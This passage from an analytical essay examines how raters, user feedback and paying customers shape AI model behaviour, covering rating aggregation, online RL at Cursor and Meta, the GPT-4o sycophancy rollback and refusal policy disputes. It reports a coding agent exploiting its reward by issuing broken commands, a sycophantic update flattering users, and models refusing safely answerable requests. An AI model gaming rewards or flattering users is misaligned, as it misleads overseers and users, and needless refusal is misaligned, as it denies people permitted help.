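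Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer who filtered raters this way would be unlikely to single out one social group for exclusion, but would still end up with a stricter pool. It is not yet known whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would perform better.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling the ratings that remain. They fine-tuned models on toxicity ratings prepared in each way and measured how much the models' toxicity changed from before fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

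| Method | What the training data contain | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating for each answer, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| Random choice | One person's rating of each answer | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only answers on which every rater agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did. Some of this advantage could come from having more data, because there were about three ratings per answer and the consensus rule discarded most answers. But averaging leaves only one rating per answer, and it did almost as well. An average can reflect a strong objection from a minority. If two people rate an answer's toxicity 2 and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. This may explain part of the difference,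 although the methods could also have produced different numbers of usable training examples.

Coyne's roles help show when a majority vote makes sense. If raters are an extension of the designers, their disagreement is mostly noise around one correct answer, and voting removes it. If raters are evidence about public opinion, their disagreement is part of what the designers want to know. Under the authority role, a majority vote may be a fair way to settle a dispute, but showing that it is fair takes a moral argument as well as a statistical one.

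### From ratings to a trained model

Developers usually base a reward model on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the answers' rewards, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards. If parents gave every answer one point less than other raters did, their comparisons would be the same, so their severity would not affect the reward model. A group's influence at this step comes from how it ranks answers. The same is true of DPO, which Ali and colleagues used for most of their results.

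Another problem arises when raters write the prompts themselves, as ordinary ChatGPT users do. If parents ask mostly about children and programmers ask mostly about code, the data do not show what parents would want from an answer about code. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* simulates an extreme case, in which some raters cared about helpfulness and wrote ordinary requests, while others cared about harmlessness and wrote provocative ones. Reward models trained on these data were less than 55% accurate at predicting what either kind of rater would prefer on the other kind's prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the prompts. Ali and colleagues avoided this confounding by drawing the answers for every participant at random from the same set.

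Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined which groups finished reward models resemble. Elle had seven open reward models score every possible answer to a set of opinion-survey questions, converted the scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in the United States. In a similar comparison with people who had rated chatbot conversations, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of the American groups by similarity tended to be alike across the seven models (average rank correlation 0.67), and the models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. Prompts that asked the reward models to favour a particular group's views did not noticeably change this.

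Elle did not trace the models back to their annotators, so the results don't show that people from the South had an outsized influence as raters. If annotators were the main influence, models trained on different people's preferences should resemble different groups. Instead, the order of the groups is similar across models, which suggests a shared cause, such as the text used in pre-training. Three of the seven models also came from the same project. The measure may contribute too, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Without an experiment that varies the raters, we can't rule out that these matches are spurious responsiveness.

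The training algorithm also affects how much raters influence a model. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the set's average. Both methods used the same ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020, so the same raters had about eight times as much effect on toxicity under DPO.

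### How much the outputs differ

To compare groups, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the models' outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. They then pooled the differences across the seven models.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in ratings | Difference in outputs |
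|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal against conservative | Emotional awareness | Liberals gave lower ratings | 0.049 higher with liberal raters (p = 0.010) |
| White against Black | Emotional awareness | White raters gave lower ratings | 0.046 higher with White raters (p = 0.001) |
| Female against male | Toxicity | Women gave higher ratings | 0.035 lower with female raters (p = 0.002) |

The toxicity result is expected, because women called more answers toxic and training pushes a model away from answers that raters call toxic. The results for emotional awareness are less intuitive, because conservative and Black participants saw more of it in the answers, but models trained on their ratings displayed less. So the direction of a group's effect on ratings is not enough to predict the direction of its effect on the model.

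One possible explanation is that generous raters approve weaker answers. Suppose a strict rater gives three answers 1, 3 and 5 for emotional awareness, a generous rater gives them 2, 4 and 5, and training treats ratings of 4 or more as approval. The strict rater then approves only the third answer, while the generous rater also approves the second. If training used only the ranking of the answers, the two raters would have the same effect, and the difference in outputs would have to come from disagreements about which answers are better. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, may also score emotional awareness more as liberal and White raters do, in which case a model could learn exactly what conservatives value and still score lower.

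The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers. If its error rate on emotional awareness were 15% for every model, a true difference of 0.066 would appear as 0.046. But if it wrongly rejected answers from one group's models 5 percentage points more often than answers from the other's, perhaps because of their style, that could produce the entire difference.

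Ali and colleagues assigned answers to raters at random, but they could not randomise who was liberal, Black or female. Liberal and conservative participants may also differ in age, education or country, and any of these could explain the difference between their models. All seven models also learned from the same people. The agreement between models suggests that the result does not depend on one model's design, but another 200 conservatives might have produced a different result. Even if the result were replicated, it would measure an effect of recruitment, not responsiveness.

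The groups' influence appeared limited to the quality they had rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). This was not because the two qualities are unrelated, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 from training on ratings of emotional awareness itself.

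Raters' traits might also reach a model through their judgements of neutral conversations. To test this, researchers fine-tuned four versions of a model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 comparisons from raters in a different country, using only conversations without political content. The American and British versions differed slightly in punctuation and length. None of the four reliably matched opinion in its own raters' country better than opinion elsewhere. With such a small model and so few comparisons, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

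### A pass-through estimate

The gender comparison gives a rough figure for how much the make-up of a pool matters. Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one lowered toxicity by 0.035. If the effect is linear, raising the female share by 10 percentage points lowers toxicity by

0.10 × 0.035 = 0.0035.

This effect is small compared with that of the developer's own choices. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084, 24 times as much. On the linear estimate, no change in the female share could produce as large a reduction.

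The effect may not be linear, though, and majority voting is one reason. Suppose three people rate each answer and each has a probability p of calling it toxic. The probability that at least two of them do so is

3p² − 2p³.

If 70% of women and 50% of men would call an answer toxic, raising the female share of the pool from 50% to 60% raises p from 60% to 62% and the chance of a "toxic" verdict from 64.8% to 67.7%. Voting turns a 2-point change into a 2.9-point change. For a milder answer that 15% of women and 5% of men would call toxic, the same shift raises p from 10% to 11%, but the chance of a "toxic" verdict rises only from 2.8% to 3.4%. A majority vote therefore strengthens a group's influence on contested answers and weakens it on answers that most people accept.

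Training can also add non-linearity. A model that is already close to zero on toxicity has little room to improve, so the first women added to a pool might have more effect than the last. Ali and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so we can't tell from their data how the effect changes in between. Finding out would require training on pools with, for example, 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women, with the same number of ratings in each pool and several random draws of raters at each percentage.

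## User feedback and retraining on usage

Unlike annotators, whom a developer chooses and instructs, users choose themselves and judge answers by their own standards. They can influence a model through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and conversations that become training data. Some companies also turn ordinary behaviour, such as keeping or deleting code that a model wrote, directly into rewards. Users also influence releases through pre-launch *A/B tests*, in which the developer gives randomly chosen users different versions of a model.

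An A/B test can only choose among versions that already exist. If two candidates refuse the same share of dieting questions, parents' feelings about refusals cannot affect the choice between them. Ratings used in training don't have this limit, because they can push a model towards answers that no earlier version gave.

### Rewards from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains on its users' behaviour within hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the training of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scheme, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

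0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. After training with a more complicated reward, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and most of the gain was fewer interruptions. Users supplied the rejections, but Cursor decided how much a rejection should cost. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 the threshold would be 50%, and the same clicks would produce a much quieter model.

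Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit the way Cursor turned behaviour into rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. An outsider who saw more questions might wrongly conclude that programmers had come to want them.

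Meta ran the cleanest published experiment on a general chatbot. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to an answer, and about 0.1% of answers get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

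| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Because only the weight varied, the weight caused the differences. The goodbyes show how a narrow signal can distort a model. People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

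The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals because users rarely react positively to being refused, and filtering the data barely helped. Giving user feedback more weight would probably reduce refusals unless the safety signal offset the effect. Meta varied only its own weighting, so it did not measure how much the model would change if users' preferences changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

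OpenAI had no such controlled comparison when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The fuller and more careful account of 2 May states as fact that the update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, alongside changes to memory, fresher data and other things, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. It also says that offline tests generally looked good, that users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model,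 and that none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, in combination, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The popular account, that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic, is plausible but stronger than OpenAI's claim.

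In mediation terms, the treatment is the new ratings signal, the proposed mediator is the influence of the primary signal, and the outcome is sycophancy. The primary signal can lose influence without changing at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

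0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w.

At w = 0.2 the lead falls from 0.20 to 0.06, and training still favours the frank answer. If another part of the update takes 0.08 off the lead, that change alone leaves a lead of 0.12, which is also harmless. With both changes the lead is −0.02 and training favours flattery. Testing each change separately would miss the problem, and removing either one would fix it. An analyst could therefore attribute all of the effect to the ratings or none of it, depending on which change was removed first.

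Working out how much each change contributed to the sycophancy would require comparing more models. The three changes that OpenAI names can be combined in eight ways. OpenAI says it usually tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it may have had the old model, a version with each change alone, and the version it released. Scoring those five for sycophancy would show whether any one change was enough to cause it. The three versions with two changes each would probably need new training runs, and the unnamed changes would add further combinations. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

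User feedback also influenced the decision to launch. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users in the A/B tests. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning version, known internally as HH, did well because users came back more often, and that managers overrode a warning from the team responsible for the model's tone. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post by varunprajan, quotes the newspaper as citing four employees as its source for the A/B result. OpenAI's own account does not specifically mention return visits.

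The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training signal. If users give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. Meta's most heavily weighted version would have won a test that counted hearts, despite its goodbyes. The sycophantic model reached the public only because training produced it and managers released it, so stopping either step would have prevented the whole effect.

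After the release, users pushed in the opposite direction. The Decoder describes a massive backlash, and OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days before it acted. Because the company went back to its March version, an analyst who compared ChatGPT's default behaviour in March and in early May would find almost no change, and would miss two strong influences from users that had cancelled out within a week.

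The users who liked the update and those who complained may have been different people. The A/B tests covered a small number of users, while the complaints came from whoever felt strongly among some 500 million weekly users. Or the same people may have liked the flattering answers at first and later tired of them, which is closer to OpenAI's first explanation. A longer A/B test would show whether users tire of flattery but could still miss a minority with strong objections.

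There is some evidence that people's immediate ratings differ from their later judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner, had a higher share of thumbs up than average. But where users had evidently acted on such help, often with signs of regret, the share was well below average. Users who had come to hold false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer, so they can't establish that users liked the distortion itself.

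OpenAI has since said that it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction and will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. If it has done so, the effect of user ratings on model outputs has changed, and an estimate from April 2025 would no longer apply.

### Users, raters and people whose data may be used

User feedback comes from a small share of a product's users, so it may not represent the rest. The people who use a chatbot, the people who rate its answers and the people whose conversations the developer may train on only partly overlap.

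Company policy defines the last of these. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, allows training on individuals' conversations with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unless they opt out. By default, it excludes business accounts and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Until 28 August 2025, Anthropic trained on users' conversations only if they submitted feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) then required people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose by 8 October whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude. Commercial customers were also excluded from training. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, but Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for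 personal data usage* (2025) classes it as opt-out, because training goes ahead unless the user disables the setting.

These rules favour some groups over others. If nurses and parents use a chatbot equally, but nurses mostly use it through a hospital's business account and parents mostly use it at home, the training data can include the parents' conversations but few of the nurses'.

OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates it, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on this feedback. Someone who opts out but clicks thumbs down when annoyed could therefore contribute only the conversations that annoyed them.

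Users rate very few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers using an internal coding assistant at Google, who rated 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. At Meta, users gave hearts to 0.1% of answers. These rates come from different products and buttons, but they give realistic values for an example. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers to questions about dieting, 200,000 of them to parents and 800,000 to other users. Parents rate 0.6% of the answers they receive, and the other users rate 0.1%.

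| | Answers received | Ratings given | Satisfied with the answers | Thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 200,000 | 1,200 | 30% | 360 |
| Other users | 800,000 | 800 | 80% | 640 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 70% | 1,000 |

Parents receive a fifth of the answers but supply 60% of the ratings. The developer sees 50% thumbs up, although 70% of answers satisfied their recipients. If parents' satisfaction fell by ten points, overall satisfaction would fall by two points but the thumbs-up share would fall by six, three times what parents' share of the answers would produce. At these rating rates, parents would supply most of the ratings whenever they received more than a seventh of the answers.

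A group can also gain influence by rating more often, even if its opinions stay the same. If parents rated twice as often, they would give 2,400 ratings and the thumbs-up share would fall to 42.5%. A campaign that asks supporters to click thumbs down whenever they see diet advice could raise participation in this way and change the model without changing anyone's preferences.

If the developer knew which users were parents, it could correct for unequal rates by weighting each group by its share of use, but privacy rules can make this difficult. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's identity before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations, which would make it hard to tell whether a hundred ratings came from a hundred people or from three.

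Reweighting also fails if satisfied and dissatisfied people within a group click at different rates. The table's 1,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down could occur if parents and others did not differ, 80% of answers were satisfactory, and dissatisfied users were four times as likely to click. The same counts could occur if half of the answers were satisfactory and everyone clicked at the same rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows that many combinations of quality and response rates generally fit the same counts, and that more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

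Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for the truth. A simple average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without outside information about response rates still missed by 22 to 33 points. Adding a rough estimate of how often people click, and how much likelier they are to click when unhappy, cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. They argue that operators can get this information from their own feedback channels. But a developer can't work out how often unhappy users click from the counts alone, and would need some other check, such as asking a random sample of users to rate an answer.

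Even a perfect random sample of users would miss much of what the parents in this example want, because they want chatbots to decline other people's questions, especially their children's. A teenager who asks for an extreme diet and gets a refusal can click thumbs down, but a parent who would have approved of the refusal is not in the conversation to rate it. More feedback from teenagers would then reduce refusals, and parents who object would have to complain to the company, cancel a subscription or write to a legislator.

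## Paying customers, default behaviour and refusals

A parent who cancels a chatbot subscription puts pressure on the developer even if she never rates an answer. The cancellation can change the model only if people at the company notice the loss, judge what caused it, and weigh the lost revenue against concerns such as safety and legal risk. They may then change the model's default behaviour, how readily it refuses requests, or which versions particular customers can use.

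In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between dissatisfied customers leaving, which he called *exit*, and complaining, which he called *voice*. When customers leave, the company loses money but can't tell from that what was wrong. Customers who complain explain the problem, but the company can safely ignore them unless it thinks they might leave or put others off. A developer may also act before it loses customers, as it might before an expected law passes, and then its revenue won't show the customers' influence.

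### Subscribers and business buyers

Individual subscribers pay a fixed price they cannot negotiate. In August 2025, VentureBeat listed ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200. Large businesses can negotiate terms, and their bills usually rise with use. The State of AI, a newsletter, relays Anthropic's claim that more than a thousand businesses each spend at least $1 million a year with it. Each would bring in at least as much revenue as about 4,200 Plus subscribers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's second-hand story about an unnamed client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, which would equal the price of a month of Plus for 25 million subscribers.

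Business buyers may care more about cost than about refusals. One executive told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential". Losing customers over price gives a developer a reason to cut its prices, but not to change its model's responses.

Revenue also gives more weight to customers who spend more. Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers who are parents paying $20 a month and 100,000 who are security engineers paying $100. The parents want the model to refuse questions about breaking into a locked phone, because their children might ask. Most of the engineers want answers, because they test phones for a living.

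| | Monthly revenue | Favour refusal | Effect of a 10-point rise on support per person | Effect of a 10-point rise on support per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | $2 million | 70% | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Engineers | $10 million | 30% | 5 points | 8.3 points |

Half of the customers favour refusal, but they account for only 37% of the revenue. If 10% of parents changed their minds, a developer that weighted customers' preferences by revenue would see a fifth of the change it would see if the same number of engineers changed theirs.

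A group's influence depends on how many of its members would cancel as well as how much they spend, because a developer loses no revenue by annoying customers who stay anyway. If 5% of the parents and 1% of the engineers would cancel over this issue, each group could cost the company $100,000 a month, and their influence would be equal. People on free plans have no payments to withdraw, but a company may still want to keep them as future subscribers.

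### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had rolled back that April. Many users objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called the change a "bait-and-switch" and ended "I'm done". The writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. By Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that he announced its return on Tuesday 12 August. It appeared in the menu for all paying users, but free users did not get it back.

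Roth reports in *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* that Altman said OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep older models. He also promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use it through the API.

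The episode is good evidence that a vocal minority of customers can change what a company offers within a week. OpenAI says it brought the model back because of feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who liked its warmth and needed time to move their work to another model. It also says this feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If so, these customers influenced the default behaviour of later models as well as which models were available.

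It is much harder to say whether the company was responding to lost sales. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to people leaving, but OpenAI itself mentions only feedback. The company may have reacted to cancellations, the fear of cancellations or just the complaints. Only paying users got the model back, which suggests that money mattered, though OpenAI may have reserved it for them just because running an extra model is expensive.

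Users had complaints besides the loss of GPT-4o. GPT-5 came with a *router*, which chooses between two models to answer each question, and Goldman (2025) blames the router for the backlash in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. OpenAI also raised subscribers' usage limits for GPT-5's reasoning mode in the same week it restored GPT-4o. If subscriptions recovered afterwards, nobody could tell which concession caused the recovery.

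The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of demand too. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had the model menu. OpenAI doesn't specify which users it counted. If it counted everyone, and 5% of them paid, then 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. They also had to select it by hand, because GPT-5.2 was the default. Some people who liked GPT-4o may have switched because OpenAI had made the newer models warmer for them, in which case their influence partly explains GPT-4o's low use. Others may have cancelled their subscriptions in August, and the figure would not include them.

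### Complaints about refusals

A refusal threshold has to balance two kinds of mistake. Let q be the probability that answering a prompt would cause harm. Let h be what a harmful answer costs the company, and c what it costs to refuse a harmless request, including the customers this drives away. Answering costs q × h on average and refusing costs (1 − q) × c, so a company that considered only these costs would refuse when

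q > c / (c + h).

If c is 1 and h is 99, the threshold is 1%. If customers become twice as likely to leave over a needless refusal, c rises to 2 and the threshold to about 2%. The model would then answer prompts it used to refuse, those with a probability of harm between 1% and 2%. The effect on the refusal rate depends on how many prompts fall in that range. Developers don't necessarily calculate a threshold like this, but any set of reward weights implies a trade-off between the two mistakes.

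OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model on 3 March, contains the clearest statement that complaints moved such a threshold. The company had "heard feedback" that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or lectured people first. It claimed that the new version "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals". In its example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. The old model first says it can't help anyone hit a real target, then offers general physics, while the new one asks about the bow, the arrow and the wind.

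One example is not a refusal rate, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports the safety tests, gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts. It does report how often each model avoided producing forbidden content on a set of difficult prompts. Subtracting those scores from 100% gives the failure rates:

| Type of content | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 16.8% | 7.9% |
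| Hate | 14.9% | 13.2% |
| Self-harm | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Sexual content | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Graphic violence | 14.8% | 21.9% |

OpenAI cautions that the two increases for violence have low statistical significance, and that the prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic. We would expect the increase for sexual content if the company had made the model less cautious in general. But failures on nonviolent illicit behaviour fell by more than half, so the update did more than reduce the model's overall caution.

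These scores can't show whether needless refusals fell, because the test counts a refusal and a harmless answer as equally safe. A model that refused every archery question would score the same as one that answered them all. To check OpenAI's claim, an outsider would have needed to give both models the same 1,000 prompts while both were available.

It is also unclear whether the complaints came from paying customers. The newsletter Data Phoenix mentions reports that GPT-5.2's tone led some people to cancel their subscriptions, but OpenAI refers only to user feedback. The update may therefore be an example of influence through user feedback, with revenue playing little part.

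### Access tiers

A developer can also set different thresholds for different customers. An *access tier* gives certain customers a different model, or the same model with different safeguards. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI planned less restrictive cyber safeguards for selected customers of its GPT-6 Astra model. A security company in such a tier could get help that the model would refuse to give the general public.

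Companies can also define tiers by age. In its January statement, OpenAI said it was making progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults, based on "treating adults like adults", and had begun predicting which users were under 18. A version for adults could satisfy people who dislike refusals without exposing teenagers to the same answers, so the parents in the dieting example might not object. OpenAI had still not released that version when it retired GPT-4o, although users had been asking for fewer restrictions.

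Anthropic made a separate version of its model, Claude Gov, for national security work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes court records of Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later resolved these problems, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This is probably the best-documented case of a large customer getting a developer to reduce refusals, though neither account includes a refusal rate.

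A customer's influence is hard to see from outside when developers offer different versions of a model to different customers. Suppose a government department accounts for 1% of a model's use and persuades the developer to give it a version that refuses 5% of its requests instead of 20%. The department's refusals fall by three-quarters, but the average over all use falls only from 20% to 19.85%. A researcher who tested the public version would find no change and might conclude that the department had no influence. Researchers who estimate a customer's influence therefore have to specify whose version of the model the estimate covers.

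### A contract dispute and a boycott

Fixing the refusals did not end the disagreement between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on 26 February.

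The department then cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and used procurement law to bar the department's other contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though it made that estimate while trying to win the dispute. In October the company was still contesting the exclusion and had not accepted the department's terms. It kept its prohibitions even though a very large buyer had complained and left.

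Anthropic may still have weighed commercial considerations. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon deal OpenAI took over was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's thousand largest customers bring in at least $1 billion a year, and refusing also attracted new users. Anthropic said it refused because current models are too unreliable to select targets and because AI surveillance threatens privacy. An outsider can't tell how much weight its managers gave to these reasons, the lost contracts or the goodwill of other customers.

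Meanwhile, the department found other suppliers. NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban* lists agreements with OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft. A customer who switches suppliers can therefore get a more compliant system even if no developer changes its model.

OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War on 27 February provoked a consumer boycott. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% between Friday and Saturday 28 February, and that one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

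Those percentages overstate the commercial damage. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can keep using ChatGPT in a browser. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so the usual weekend dip may explain much of the fall. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, which makes large percentage gains easier for Claude.

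OpenAI nevertheless responded within three days. A 2 March update to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced new contract language that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. According to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*, Altman admitted that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the revision to the backlash but adds that the parties had not yet formally signed it.

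The new wording restricts what one customer may do with OpenAI's models. OpenAI mentions no change in how ChatGPT answers the public, and it had already kept control of its technical safeguards under the original agreement. The boycott is therefore evidence that consumers can influence a contract, but not that they changed a model's behaviour.

The boycott cannot have caused the reduction in refusals that OpenAI promised with GPT-5.3 Instant. The model came out on 3 March, in the middle of the boycott, so a careless before-and-after comparison could suggest a link. But OpenAI had been promising fewer refusals since January, and the version it evaluated for its system card had shipped on 26 February, two days before the uninstalls jumped.

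### When demand and behaviour affect each other

The timing is rarely so clear, because customers react to a model's behaviour while the developer reacts to its customers. Economists call this *simultaneity*. Let S be the percentage change in a developer's sales and R the change in its refusal rate, in percentage points. Suppose that each extra point of refusals costs 2% of sales, and that the developer cuts refusals by a quarter of a point for each 1% of sales it loses:

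S = −2R + u

R = 0.25S + v.

Here u is everything else that affects sales, such as prices and rival models' abilities, and v is everything else that affects refusals, such as a new safety concern.

If a rival cuts its prices and u is −6, the two equations give a 4% fall in sales and a 1-point fall in refusals. If a safety scare makes v equal to 3, sales again fall by 4%, but refusals rise by 2 points. Suppose u and v are unrelated and vary by the same amount. An analyst who saw only sales and refusals, and regressed refusals on sales, would get a coefficient of −0.35 instead of the true 0.25. The developer would appear to become stricter when it lost customers, although losing customers actually makes it less strict.

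More data would not remove this bias. The analyst needs something that changes sales without affecting refusals in any other way. In 1928 the economist Philip Wright used this idea to separate supply from demand in the market for flaxseed. A price cut by a rival chatbot company might work, but rivals often change prices when they release a more capable model, and the developer may respond to that release by changing its own model's behaviour.

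New releases also change many things at once. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant refused less, searched the web better and, when it could use the web, made up facts 26.8% less often on questions in areas such as medicine and law. If subscriptions had risen that month, any of these improvements could have been the cause, as could the price or a competitor's mistakes.

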